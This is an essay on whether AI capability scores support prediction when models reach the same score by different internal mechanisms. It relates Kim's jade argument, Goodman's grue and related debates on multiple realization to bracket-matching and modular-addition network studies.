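# Multiply realized AI capabilities: when does a capability score support prediction?

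## What it means to project from an AI capability score

Developers and researchers test AI models by giving them sets of problems and counting the correct answers. They often treat the score as a measure of something more general, such as reasoning or legal knowledge, and use it to predict how a model will do on problems outside the test. But two models can earn the same score while computing their answers in different ways, which complicates the prediction. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar situation since the 1960s, in which creatures with very different nervous systems all seem to feel pain. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that a property with such varied physical bases is like jade, which is two minerals under one name, and supports no laws of its own. If his argument applies to AI, describing a model as good at "reasoning" may be a poor basis for predicting how it will do on new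 problems.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind it had trained on. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A counting rule accepts a string if the totals are equal, o(n) = c(n). A nesting rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers had built the training and test strings so that each one satisfied both rules or neither, which meant a model could classify them all correctly using either rule.

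They then gave the models 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(", where the totals match but the order is wrong. One large group of models accepted almost all of them, as the counting rule requires. Another group mostly rejected them, and a few models judged by the first bracket alone. Models from the two main groups have practically the same scores on the original test. What should an evaluator who knows only those scores expect from one of these models on a new kind of string, or from another model that has just scored 99%?

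### Labels, scores and realizers

A *capability label* is a general term for something models can do, such as "reasoning" or "bracket matching". A *capability score* is a number from a test that people take to measure what a label names. A score of 99% on a bracket-matching test covers only the strings in the test, but the label also applies to strings that nobody has tried. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends such labels on the grounds that they help describe, predict and evaluate what models do, without assuming that a model has reasoning as an inner attribute. On this view, a label that supports no predictions loses much of its justification.

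Here, a *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a model produces its answers on a task. The other terms come from philosophy. A *functional property*, such as being a corkscrew, is one that a thing has because of what it does, whatever it is made of. A *realizer* is the lower-level property or mechanism that gives a system a higher-level property. *Multiple realization* occurs when one higher-level property has different realizers in different systems, or in one system on different occasions. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew both remove corks, but according to *functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020), they do so through different causal powers.

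Two objects count as different realizations only if their physical differences change how they do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's argument that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realizations, since the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. The Blog of the APA's *on multiple realization* (2017) makes the same distinction for watches. A digital and an analogue watch keep time by different kinds of mechanism, whereas two analogue watches with minute hands of different lengths are variants of one kind. By the same standard, two neural networks whose internal numbers differ because training started from different random values may still work by the same mechanism.

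A computational example comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, who trained small networks to add on a dial of 59 numbers, where a sum that passes the top starts again from zero. Both kinds of network that they describe place each number at an angle on a circle. A "Clock" network adds the two angles. A "Pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which falls inside the circle, and works out which slice it lies in. For inputs a and b, each network gives every candidate answer c a value Q and chooses the c with the highest. With w as the angular step between neighbouring numbers (a network can use several step sizes at once), the idealized formulas are:

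Clock: Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not contain c and never reaches zero on a dial of 59, so it does not change the ranking of the candidates. But it shrinks the gap between the best candidate and the rest when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. A Pizza network is therefore fragile at these inputs, where a Clock network is not, even if both give the right answer every time.

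Later work disputes how much the two kinds of network differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a method for recovering a number from its remainders). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise argues that networks trained on this task tend to arrive at a common structure. These findings are compatible with the original one, because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on the level of description. The two corkscrews also share a mechanism if it is described only as "pulls the cork by leverage". Which level matters depends on what someone wants to predict.

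The addition networks also differ from the bracket models in that an evaluator can test them on every possible input. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and two networks that get them all right compute the same function. This is multiple realization in the strict sense, provided the networks' mechanisms count as different. The bracket models all classify the test strings correctly but differ on other strings, so the score doesn't establish whether they share anything that deserves the name "bracket matching".

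### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman gave the general form of this difficulty in the 1950s and called it the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* leads up to it with two examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so something other than form must determine which generalizations their instances support.

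Goodman then made the problem harder. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, and let t be some future time. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

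Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether it does depends on the language one starts from. "Bleen" applies to things that are examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which mentions a time.

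Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used predicates in the past. They have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same track record, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. Goodman called a hypothesis *projectible* if it has positive instances, no counterexamples and some undecided cases, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither overrides the other, he called both "nonprojectible".

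The bracket models fit that last description fairly well. Before anyone tests them on the new strings, "this model checks nesting" and "this model compares totals" have the same supporting instances and no counterexamples, and neither "nesting" nor "counting" is clearly the better entrenched word. Nobody expects emeralds found after t to be blue, but many of the trained models followed each of the two bracket rules.

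Ordinary benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) raise the same problem, though the competing descriptions of the capability are less tidy. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that success on a set of legal questions fits "general legal reasoning", but also "answering legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". Adding more questions written under the same rules may not distinguish between these descriptions. Entrenchment offers limited help because "reasoning" earned its long record of successful use in predictions about people, and whether that record applies to language models is in doubt.

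A test can separate rival hypotheses if they predict different results. *Position* (2026), on the use of complex models in science, illustrates this with Mendel's peas. When both parents are hybrids, Mendel's theory predicts four combinations of two traits in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A cruder hypothesis, that each dominant trait appears independently with a fixed probability of 3/4, predicts the same ratio, since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Counting more offspring of the same cross therefore can't decide between the two hypotheses. Results from a set of different crosses can, because only Mendel's theory fits them all.

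### Success if the model "tried"

An evaluator who has found tests that separate the plausible rivals still needs to know what must be true of a model for a capability label to apply to it. The most developed answer is in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), which adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the relevant queries, the model succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of sampling answers.

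Harding and Sharadin explain each part of the definition with the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. The definition includes "reliably" because one correct verdict could be luck. It includes "some set of background conditions" because Kevin does not lose his ability in a badly lit room. Similarly, a language model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. The condition about trying is there to rule out coincidental success. Kevin might have memorized these particular vases and their labels, or he might be separating vases in good condition from damaged ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Either way, his perfect record would be no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

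For models, they propose a behavioural test of trying. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. "Trying" in this sense requires no will or intention. Suppose a model is instructed to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. It answers correctly, but it would still output 57 if 23 were replaced with 24, so addition is not the best explanation of its answer.

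The distinction also explains how a model can keep a capability when its score falls. Training a model on human preferences can make it produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin think such training usually changes how often the model tries, but leaves the conditional "if it tries, it succeeds" intact. Their account has a known problem, inherited from the analysis of human ability. If training made it impossible to get the model to try, the conditional might still be true even though the model had intuitively lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix, which is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that, if tried, would typically result in X.

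The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right verdict on all vases, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he can use it to detect forgeries. Mechanism can still matter as evidence. They concede that behaviour alone doesn't determine the best explanation of an output, and that finding it may require looking inside the model. Even then, models with quite different internal computations could qualify as having the same capability. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both have the capability to add, though they compute sums differently.

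The bracket models are a less simple case. If an evaluator changes a properly nested string into one with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, a counting model still accepts it, so its outputs are directed at counting. But Harding and Sharadin hold that evaluators should consider only changes the model could encounter where it will be used. In a setting where such misordered strings never occur, the counting model would qualify as able to check nesting there. This seems right for someone who will use it only in that setting. It also means that a true capability claim applies only to a range of cases, and a test score does not show how wide that range is.

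### Three projections from one score

A *projection* is an inference from observed cases to specified unobserved ones. The tested cases or models are its source population, and the ones the prediction is about are its target population. Three kinds of projection from capability scores need separate treatment because each has a different target and needs different evidence to support it.

Projection to *untested tasks* keeps the model fixed and changes the problems. Its success depends on whether the rules that fit the test results also agree on the new tasks. The bracket score supports a confident forecast for more strings of the original kind, but not for strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. *Position* reports a similar pattern outside language models, in a simulation where 22 models from three families made nearly identical predictions within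 the range of their data but diverged substantially outside it.

Projecting to *the effects of interventions* means predicting what happens when someone alters the model, for instance by training it further or disabling a component. A perfect score can be almost useless for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's representation of its inputs to three circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, and with one circle it fell to 32.8%. A Clock network reduced to three circles still scored 100%, a difference nobody could have predicted by testing the networks on ordinary sums.

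Evidence about a model's internals can support projection to untested inputs and still be misleading about interventions. Li and colleagues found that certain attention patterns (records of which symbols a network weights most heavily) predicted that a bracket model would follow the nesting rule on new strings. But when they disabled the components responsible for those patterns, they found that some had been making the model less likely to follow the rule.

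Projecting a score to *future models* means making a prediction about a different model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses the corresponding problem for mechanisms, namely what would justify expecting a circuit found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to appear in another model. For scores, the answer depends on the forecast. A steady trend might support predicting the next model's score on the same test even if the mechanism changes, but predicting how that model will handle new tasks requires some reason to think that training will produce a similar rule again.

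The bracket experiment gives a modest reason of that kind. Two-layer and three-layer networks learned either rule, depending on the training settings and the random starting point, and the two-layer ones leaned more towards nesting. One-layer networks never learned nesting. An evaluator given a third model, trained in the same way and scoring 99%, would learn more about its answer to "())(" from knowing that it has one layer than from the score.

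## Kim's argument that a property with heterogeneous realizers supports no laws

The jade argument grew out of a dispute about pain. Some philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s held that pain is a state of the brain, much as water is H2O. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam pointed out that this theory requires a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Such a state is possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so it fails if even one state that octopuses and mammals share, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one does. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which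 depends on how an animal's inputs, behaviour and other internal states relate to each other.

Defenders of the brain-state theory could make the obvious reply that pain is the state of having either the human brain state or the octopus one. Putnam dismissed this reply as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously, but he did not explain what was wrong with it.

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues against the view that every science reduces to physics through "bridge laws", which match each kind of thing in the higher science to a kind of thing in physics. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", and Fodor saw no chance that it would name a kind of thing in physics. He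 concluded that economics and psychology have kinds of their own and would be needed even if physics were complete.

This conclusion depends on the premise that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not itself a kind. For Fodor, a term names a kind in a science if it appears in that science's laws. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. It follows that sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat, but Fodor did not think this truth was a law. He admitted that nobody is strictly obliged to agree, but said that anyone who disagrees needs another account of what a kind is. Sober (1999) replied in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that this shows only that denying the premise has drawbacks. He also argued that some respectable laws look disjunctive. The law that water boils above 100°C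 at a certain pressure covers water at 101°C, at 102°C and so on.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that psychological properties have heterogeneous realizers, but he thought Fodor's reasoning was circular. Fodor denied that a disjunction of realizers is a kind because it appears in no laws, and denied that statements containing it are laws because it is not a kind. Kim wanted an independent reason why such disjunctions are unfit for laws, and the one he found also threatens the psychological kinds that Fodor was trying to protect.

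### Is jade green?

According to Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, the word "jade" had all the features of a name for a single natural kind until the 1860s, when it was found to cover two minerals with different chemical structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim considers the generalization "jade is green". Before the discovery, people could reasonably have taken this for a law supported by millions of green samples. Afterwards it amounts to two claims, "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green".

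The generalization that jade is green resembles a law in one way, because it also tells us what would be true of things that are not jade. If a pebble that isn't jade were jade, it would be jadeite or nephrite, and green either way. But a law should also be projectible, like Goodman's generalization about copper and unlike the one about third sons. "All the coins in my pockets are copper" is not projectible, because we can establish it only by checking every coin.

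Kim then asks us to imagine rechecking the records and finding that all the millions of green samples were jadeite. Each sample is still a positive instance of "jade is green", since it is both jade and green. But we should no longer consider the generalization well confirmed, because the samples strongly support the claim that jadeite is green and have no bearing on nephrite.

He backs this up with a general argument about what would happen if positive instances always confirmed generalizations that begin with "F or H":

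1. Suppose that people have observed many Fs, that all of them were G, and that "all Fs are G" is well confirmed as a result.
2. Anything that is F is also "F or H", whatever H may be. The same observations are therefore positive instances of "everything that is F or H is G".
3. If positive instances confirm generalizations of this form, that one is well confirmed too.
4. It implies "all Hs are G".
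5. Whatever a well-confirmed statement implies is itself well confirmed, so "all Hs are G" is well confirmed, although nobody has looked at a single H.

Kim considers this kind of confirmation too easy and illegitimate, and he blames the assumption in step 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives an example in which F is sexually active men, H is sexually active women, and G is "does not become pregnant". Observations of men would then confirm that no sexually active woman becomes pregnant.

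The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its version of the argument on a stronger principle, that evidence for a statement is also evidence for anything the statement implies. This principle is false. Learning that a playing card is red raises the probability that it is the queen of hearts from 1/52 to 1/26. "It is the queen of hearts" implies "it is a queen", but the probability that the card is a queen stays at 1/13. Kim says in a footnote that he isn't relying on the stronger principle. He needs only the claim in step 5, which is true if "well confirmed" means "highly probable", since a statement is never more probable than what it implies.

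Kim's argument applies to a property described with "or" only when the things on either side of the "or" lack the similarity that would justify projecting from one to the other. A critic might object that the argument proves too much, because every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, so "all emeralds are green" also splits into two claims, and nobody thinks that makes it a worse generalization. Kim answers that "African emerald or non-African emerald" is just a long name for emerald, which is a perfectly good kind. We believe that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the way that justifies projection, and that jadeite does not resemble nephrite in that way.

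This answer meets the objection, but it makes the argument depend on beliefs about minerals rather than on logic. Kim suggests in another footnote that two kinds are heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. That cannot be his reason for calling jadeite and nephrite heterogeneous, or his argument would be circular in the same way as Fodor's. His reason is that a mineral's microscopic structure determines and explains many of its important properties, so a difference in structure is a reason not to assume that what holds of one mineral will hold of the other.

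### From jade to pain

Kim thinks that pain is in the same position, given what he calls the Physical Realization Thesis. The thesis is that a creature with a given type of physical structure is in pain exactly when a certain physical state occurs in it, and that regularities involving pain hold because of causal connections among these states, which also explain the regularities. He thinks most functionalists accept both claims.

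Suppose that one neural state realizes pain in humans, another in reptiles, and a third in imaginary Martians, and that experiments on humans have strongly confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If the thesis is right, this happens because of the way human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human results give us no reason to expect that such pains cause anxiety in Martians. The generalization about pain may be no more unified than the one about jade.

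Functionalists often reply that pain is a single, more abstract property, that of having some property with the typical causes and effects of pain. Kim responds that having one of several properties is the same thing as having their disjunction. If the three neural states are the only ones that play the pain role, then pain just is the property of being in the human state, the reptile state or the Martian state. A functionalist then can't say that pain is fit for laws but the disjunction isn't. Fodor had already maintained that "it is a law that" does not behave like an ordinary logical context, which might allow "pain" to appear in a law where the equivalent disjunction could not. Kim thinks this only shows where the problem lies. Fodor stood by his original conclusion in a 1997 passage quoted in The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*.

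### The argument from causal powers

The jade argument is about evidence. Kim also gives a direct argument about what a scientific kind is. With the assumption about heterogeneity written out as a separate premise, it runs as follows:

1. **Physical realization.** Creatures have mental properties in virtue of their physical properties, and regularities among the mental ones hold because of causal connections among the physical ones.
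2. **Causal inheritance.** If a creature has a mental property on some occasion in virtue of having a certain physical property, then that instance of the mental property has exactly the causal powers of the physical one.
3. **Causal individuation of kinds.** Things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
4. **Heterogeneity.** The physical properties that realize a given mental property in different creatures differ in their causal powers.
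5. **Conclusion.** Instances of the mental property with different realizers belong to different scientific kinds. The property is therefore not a scientific kind itself, but is "sundered" into as many kinds as it has realizers.

Kim defends causal inheritance by arguing that anyone who denies it must accept that new causal powers appear at the mental level and that nothing at the physical level accounts for them, which he thinks no serious physicalist could tolerate. The principle applies only to particular instances, so that this pain, in this person, can do what the underlying neural state can do. Kim offers no evidence that the realizers are heterogeneous, and he doesn't need to, because his opponents had been insisting on it for twenty-five years.

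The idea of a law connects the two arguments. Causal powers involve laws, and laws are projectible regularities. If nobody can project from some pains to others, then pain does not appear in laws and is not a causal kind. Kim describes this reasoning as rough and says he has not worked it out in detail.

In *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), McClamrock accepts causal inheritance but disputes that Kim's conclusion follows from it. Some classifications by causal powers will separate pains with different realizers, since a complete physical description of each would do so. But the conclusion requires that every such classification separate them, and the premises don't establish that. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by only some of their causal powers, using mass, position and movement but ignoring chemical composition. A psychologist could likewise classify pains by some of their causal powers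 and group together pains with different realizers.

This seems right, and the premise about kinds allows for it, since it requires only *similar* causal powers. Two realizers can be similar enough for one generalization and too different for another. The human and Martian states must both do whatever belongs to the pain role, or they would not be realizers of pain. If the role includes withdrawing from the cause of injury, "pain makes creatures withdraw" holds for both. But if the role doesn't include becoming anxious when pain comes at random intervals, humans and Martians could differ in this because they are wired differently. The argument from causal powers therefore has to be made separately for each generalization. It shows that a shared role does not guarantee shared behaviour outside the role, but such behaviour may still occur.

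### Local reduction

Kim did not think that his argument turned psychology into something like alchemy. Psychological states have physical realizers, and so science can explain them, though perhaps not all at once. He proposed "local reductions", which use bridge laws restricted to one type of physical structure. For a structure type S, a mental property M and its realizer P, such a law has the form:

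If x is of type S, then x has M if and only if x has P.

With enough laws of this form for humans, neuroscience could explain human psychology, and other sets of laws would do the same for reptiles and Martians. A general theory of pain would be these separate theories joined by "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other reductionists found a model for this in physics. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it is something different in a solid and in a plasma, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it has no molecules. Physicists still regard the reduction of temperature as a success.

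A species may be too broad a group, since people's brains differ and a single brain changes as it develops or recovers from injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists evidently believe members of a species are alike enough to make their research worthwhile, and that they are probably right. He adds that if people did turn out to differ greatly, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, although the groups sharing a physical basis might be too small to be worth studying. He concludes that a science of human psychology is possible only because, fortunately, humans do not differ too much in the physical respects that matter to psychology.

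Kim explains what remains of pain in general by distinguishing concepts from properties. A concept is tied to the meaning of a word, whereas a property is a feature of things in the world and part of the world's causal structure. Socrates had the concept of water but not the concept of H2O, even though being water and being H2O are arguably one property. (Putnam had used the same distinction to argue that temperature could be molecular energy without the two terms meaning the same.) People share a concept of jade because they apply the word by criteria such as colour and hardness, but it doesn't follow that jade is a single kind of thing in nature.

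In the same way, people may share a concept of pain although no single property corresponds to it. Creatures would still be in pain, just as there are tables even though no science has laws about tables as such. The other option is to accept disjunctive properties and count pain as one. Kim did not promote either view, but he warned that on both, psychologists should be careful with inductions from one type of creature to another. Longy concludes instead from the history of jade that we need to recognize two sorts of natural kind, scientific and common.

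### The argument applied to a capability label

Suppose several AI models earn the same score on a bracket-matching test, some by mechanism A and others by mechanism B. An evaluator calls them all "good at bracket matching" and wants to predict how they will do on a new task. Kim's argument, applied to this case, implies that the label supports no such prediction across the whole group, because the models have nothing relevant in common beyond the score.

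Kim's premises about physical realization and causal inheritance apply to AI models almost unchanged, and they are easier to accept for models than for minds. A model's answer results from its input, its internal numbers and sometimes a random draw. We are not tempted to think that a capability for bracket matching influences the answer in addition to the computation.

The premise about kinds carries over to AI models as a standard for useful groupings. A label supports a given projection to the extent that the models it covers have mechanisms that behave similarly in the target cases. This standard is a rule of method, so experiments on models can't establish it. McClamrock's point applies here too, so the same label may meet the standard for one set of target cases but not for another.

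Kim could assume that realizers are heterogeneous because his opponents already accepted it, but anyone applying his argument to AI needs evidence that the models work differently. Equal scores are not evidence that they work differently or that they work alike. The argument also requires that the difference in mechanism affect the cases the evaluator wants to predict. The counting and nesting networks that Li and colleagues trained meet both conditions if those cases include misordered strings. The Clock and Pizza networks also have different mechanisms, but the difference does not undermine predictions about ordinary sums.

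The distinction between concepts and properties also applies to capability labels. "Good at bracket matching" is a usable concept because an evaluator can apply it by a clear criterion, such as a score above 99%. But meeting that criterion doesn't show that the models share a property that would produce similar results on another task. Someone who follows Kim would make separate predictions for A-models and B-models, as he recommends separate psychologies for humans and Martians, although splitting labels has practical drawbacks.

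### A worked example with two mechanisms

Let HA be the hypothesis that models with mechanism A succeed on a certain new task, and HB the hypothesis that models with mechanism B do. Before any tests, each has a probability of 0.5. The evaluator then tests many models on the task and they all succeed, but they all turn out to be A-models, just as every sample of jade turned out to be jadeite. For simplicity, suppose that these results make HA certain.

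If the two hypotheses are independent, there are four equally likely possibilities at the start: both true, only HA true, only HB true, and neither true. The results eliminate the two in which HA is false. The other two remain equally likely, so the probability of HB is still 0.5. But the probability that all the models succeed, which requires both hypotheses to be true, has risen from 0.25 to 0.5.

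The tests have made the generalization twice as probable only because half of it has been checked. Someone could easily mistake this for the way green emeralds support "all emeralds are green", where the examined cases also make the same result more likely in unexamined ones. More tests of A-models will not help, because "all the models succeed" implies HB and so can't become more probable than HB, which stays at 0.5.

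Now suppose the evaluator had some reason to think that the two mechanisms would perform equally well, so that the probability of HB given HA is 0.9. Each hypothesis still has a starting probability of 0.5, so the probability is 0.45 that both are true, 0.45 that neither is, 0.05 that only HA is, and 0.05 that only HB is. The same tests on the same A-models now raise the probability of HB from 0.5 to 0.9.

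| | HA and HB independent | HA and HB linked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of HB given HA | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| HB before the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HB after the tests | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "All succeed" before the tests | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "All succeed" after the tests | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The result does not depend on the tests being conclusive. If they raise the probability of HA only to 0.95, and bear on HB only through HA, the probability of HB rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 in the linked case and doesn't change in the independent case.

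The calculation is the same whether the evaluator describes the models with one word or with an "or". Sober makes the general point that disjunctiveness has no special meaning in Bayesian theories of confirmation. These theories treat two terms alike if the terms are known to apply to the same things as a matter of law. This counts against the view that a disjunctive property is unprojectible because of its form. It doesn't show that the property is projectible either, because calling A-models and B-models by a single name, such as "good reasoners", doesn't change the probability of HB given HA.

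Projecting from one emerald to the next also requires a link, the belief that emeralds tend to be alike in colour, and projecting from one A-model to another requires a similar belief about A-models. This is easy to miss because the example treats HA as a single hypothesis. So emeralds differ from jade in that we have good reason to accept the link for emeralds and, if Kim is right, no such reason for jade.

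An evaluator may care less about the generalization than about the next model, and these can come apart. Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, treats the support that observations give to a generalization and the support they give to a prediction about the next case as separate issues. Suppose that the hypotheses are independent, that A-models have passed, and that the evaluator doesn't know which mechanism the next model has. If a is the share of A-models among the models it might be, the probability that it succeeds is:

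a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.5

This gives 0.95 if nine in ten are A-models, 0.75 if half are, and 0.5 if none are. The score can therefore support good predictions as long as most new models with that score use mechanism A. Sober's 1999 paper gives a medical example with the same structure. If cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, the risk of cancer from smoking is an average of the two risks, weighted by how common each carcinogen is. He doubts that such an average is a law, if laws must hold equally at all times, because the proportions can change.

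However, the evaluator needs the link to predict B-models from A-models, and a shared score does not provide it, just as it did not for the counting and nesting networks. Anyone who proposes 0.9 instead of 0.5 has to name something else the two mechanisms share and explain why it is relevant to the new task.

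## Replies that deny a functional property is a disjunction

Functionalists propose that different realizers share the functional property itself. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) explains that they regard pain as a *second-order* property, which a creature has by having some other property that plays the pain role. Kim replaces "some property that plays the role" with a list of the properties that play it. If functionalists can block that step, pain may be a single property, and so may a capability.

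An invented capability label can help test their replies. Let "six-digit addition" apply to any model that outputs the correct sum of any two whole numbers of up to six digits, and suppose two models qualify. The *carrying* model works from right to left and passes carries along, as children learn to do at school. The *look-ahead* model writes its answer from left to right. To check whether a carry will reach a column, it looks at up to six columns to the right and stops at the first one whose two digits don't add up to exactly nine. If they add up to ten or more, the model adds a carry. If they add up to less than nine, or if it finds no such column, it doesn't. Six columns are always enough for six-digit numbers, so both models get every sum right.

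### From a role to a list

Kim's step would make six-digit addition the same property as having either the carrying mechanism or the look-ahead mechanism. This can't be right as it stands, because a third model might look up every answer in an enormous table and so have six-digit addition without either mechanism.

A system can also have a mechanism on the list and lack the capability, because a mechanism does a job only in the right surroundings. McClamrock points out that the same processor operation can set a carry digit at one moment and add a letter to a line of text at another. A model with a carrying mechanism whose results never reached its output would have a mechanism on the list but be unable to add. Bermúdez and Cahen (2020), in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, include a similar condition in explaining Fodor's view. Brains and silicon chips could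 both have the causal profile that defines a mental kind, provided they are properly connected to everything else.

Kim can repair the step by lengthening the list until it covers every possible realizer, each described together with its surroundings. *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move* (Jaworski) uses the term "disjunctive move" for the general strategy of matching a mental property to a disjunction of physical ones. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, takes the strategy seriously. If a list contains every physical property that could realize pain without violating a law of nature, then in any situation those laws permit, a creature is in pain exactly when it has a property on the list. Block calls two properties related in this way *nomically equivalent*.

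Block answers the objection that such an ugly list has no place in a law by pointing out that laws can guarantee a truth that is not itself a law. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then every metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. Nobody would call this second statement a law, but the laws of nature guarantee it. Block is also unpersuaded by the objection that the list would be infinite. He replies that nobody has explained why an infinite list would be useless for reducing psychology to physics, and that the list may be finite if the universe is finite.

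Nomic equivalence gives Kim most of what he wanted from identity, but Block notes a gap. Projectibility usually concerns what people are justified in believing, and someone who doesn't know that two properties are equivalent may be justified in projecting one but not the other. For example, an evaluator who has seen fifty models that can do six-digit addition pass a further test may reasonably expect the next such model to pass, but would have less reason to expect this after learning that all fifty add by carrying. Kim therefore needs a notion of evidential support that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Block assumes for the sake of argument that there is one, and it follows that pain and the disjunction of its realizers are either both projectible or both unprojectible.

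So functionalists gain little by insisting that a functional property isn't literally a disjunction of its realizers. But if there are good grounds for projecting pain from one type of creature to another, the equivalence means that the same grounds apply to the disjunction, however strange it looks.

### Fodor on laws about pain

Fodor returned to the subject in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) and looked for such grounds in the success of the sciences. Loewer's *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009) quotes the main passages. Fodor argued that the existence of sciences such as economics is evidence of reliable large-scale regularities, and that the mechanisms behind these regularities are usually heterogeneous. For example, Gresham's law is supposed to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s when large quantities of paper money entered the economy,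 and it is meant to hold whatever the money is made of.

This suggests a way to tell a multiply realized property from a merely disjunctive one: only the multiply realized property has laws that hold across its realizers. Jade is merely disjunctive if nothing lawlike is true of it beyond what is true of jadeite and nephrite separately. Whether pain is like jade depends on how the world is. Fodor wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains", which seems to mean that philosophers can't rule such laws out in advance.

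McClamrock readily concedes to Kim that there may well be no interesting causal classification that includes jadeite and nephrite and nothing else. But he considers jade a poor model for psychology and prefers examples from sciences that have had some success. One of his examples is a variable in a computer program. While the program runs, the variable may move between memory locations, from fast memory to disk, or from an ordinary format to a compressed one. The physical states that store it typically share nothing that distinguishes them from the states that store other variables. Programmers still predict correctly that the variable will return the last value stored in it. They would be wrong to project its read time from memory to disk, since disks are much slower.

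Kim could still ask why such different mechanisms should produce the same regularity. Fodor raised the question himself, in the form "why is there anything except physics?", and admitted that he didn't know the answer or even how to think about it.

The admission is less damaging than it might seem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone knew how. But observations of human pain alone are no better evidence for laws about pain in general than samples of green jadeite are for the colour of nephrite. Observing several kinds of realizer would help, because each further kind that fit the law would make it more reasonable to expect the next to fit too. Fodor's answer is therefore most useful to investigators who have already sampled several kinds of realizer.

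Loewer objects on different grounds. Fodor and Kim both accept that everything the other sciences study is made of physical things, and that the laws of physics are complete. If so, the physical facts and laws already settle whatever regularities economists find. Loewer distinguishes two versions of the claim that economics is still independent of physics. On the *metaphysical* version, the laws of economics exist in addition to those of physics. On the *light* version, physics determines all the lawful structure there is, and economists describe the parts that matter to them, using their own concepts and evidence. A biologist, for example, can have evidence for one of Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes it hold.

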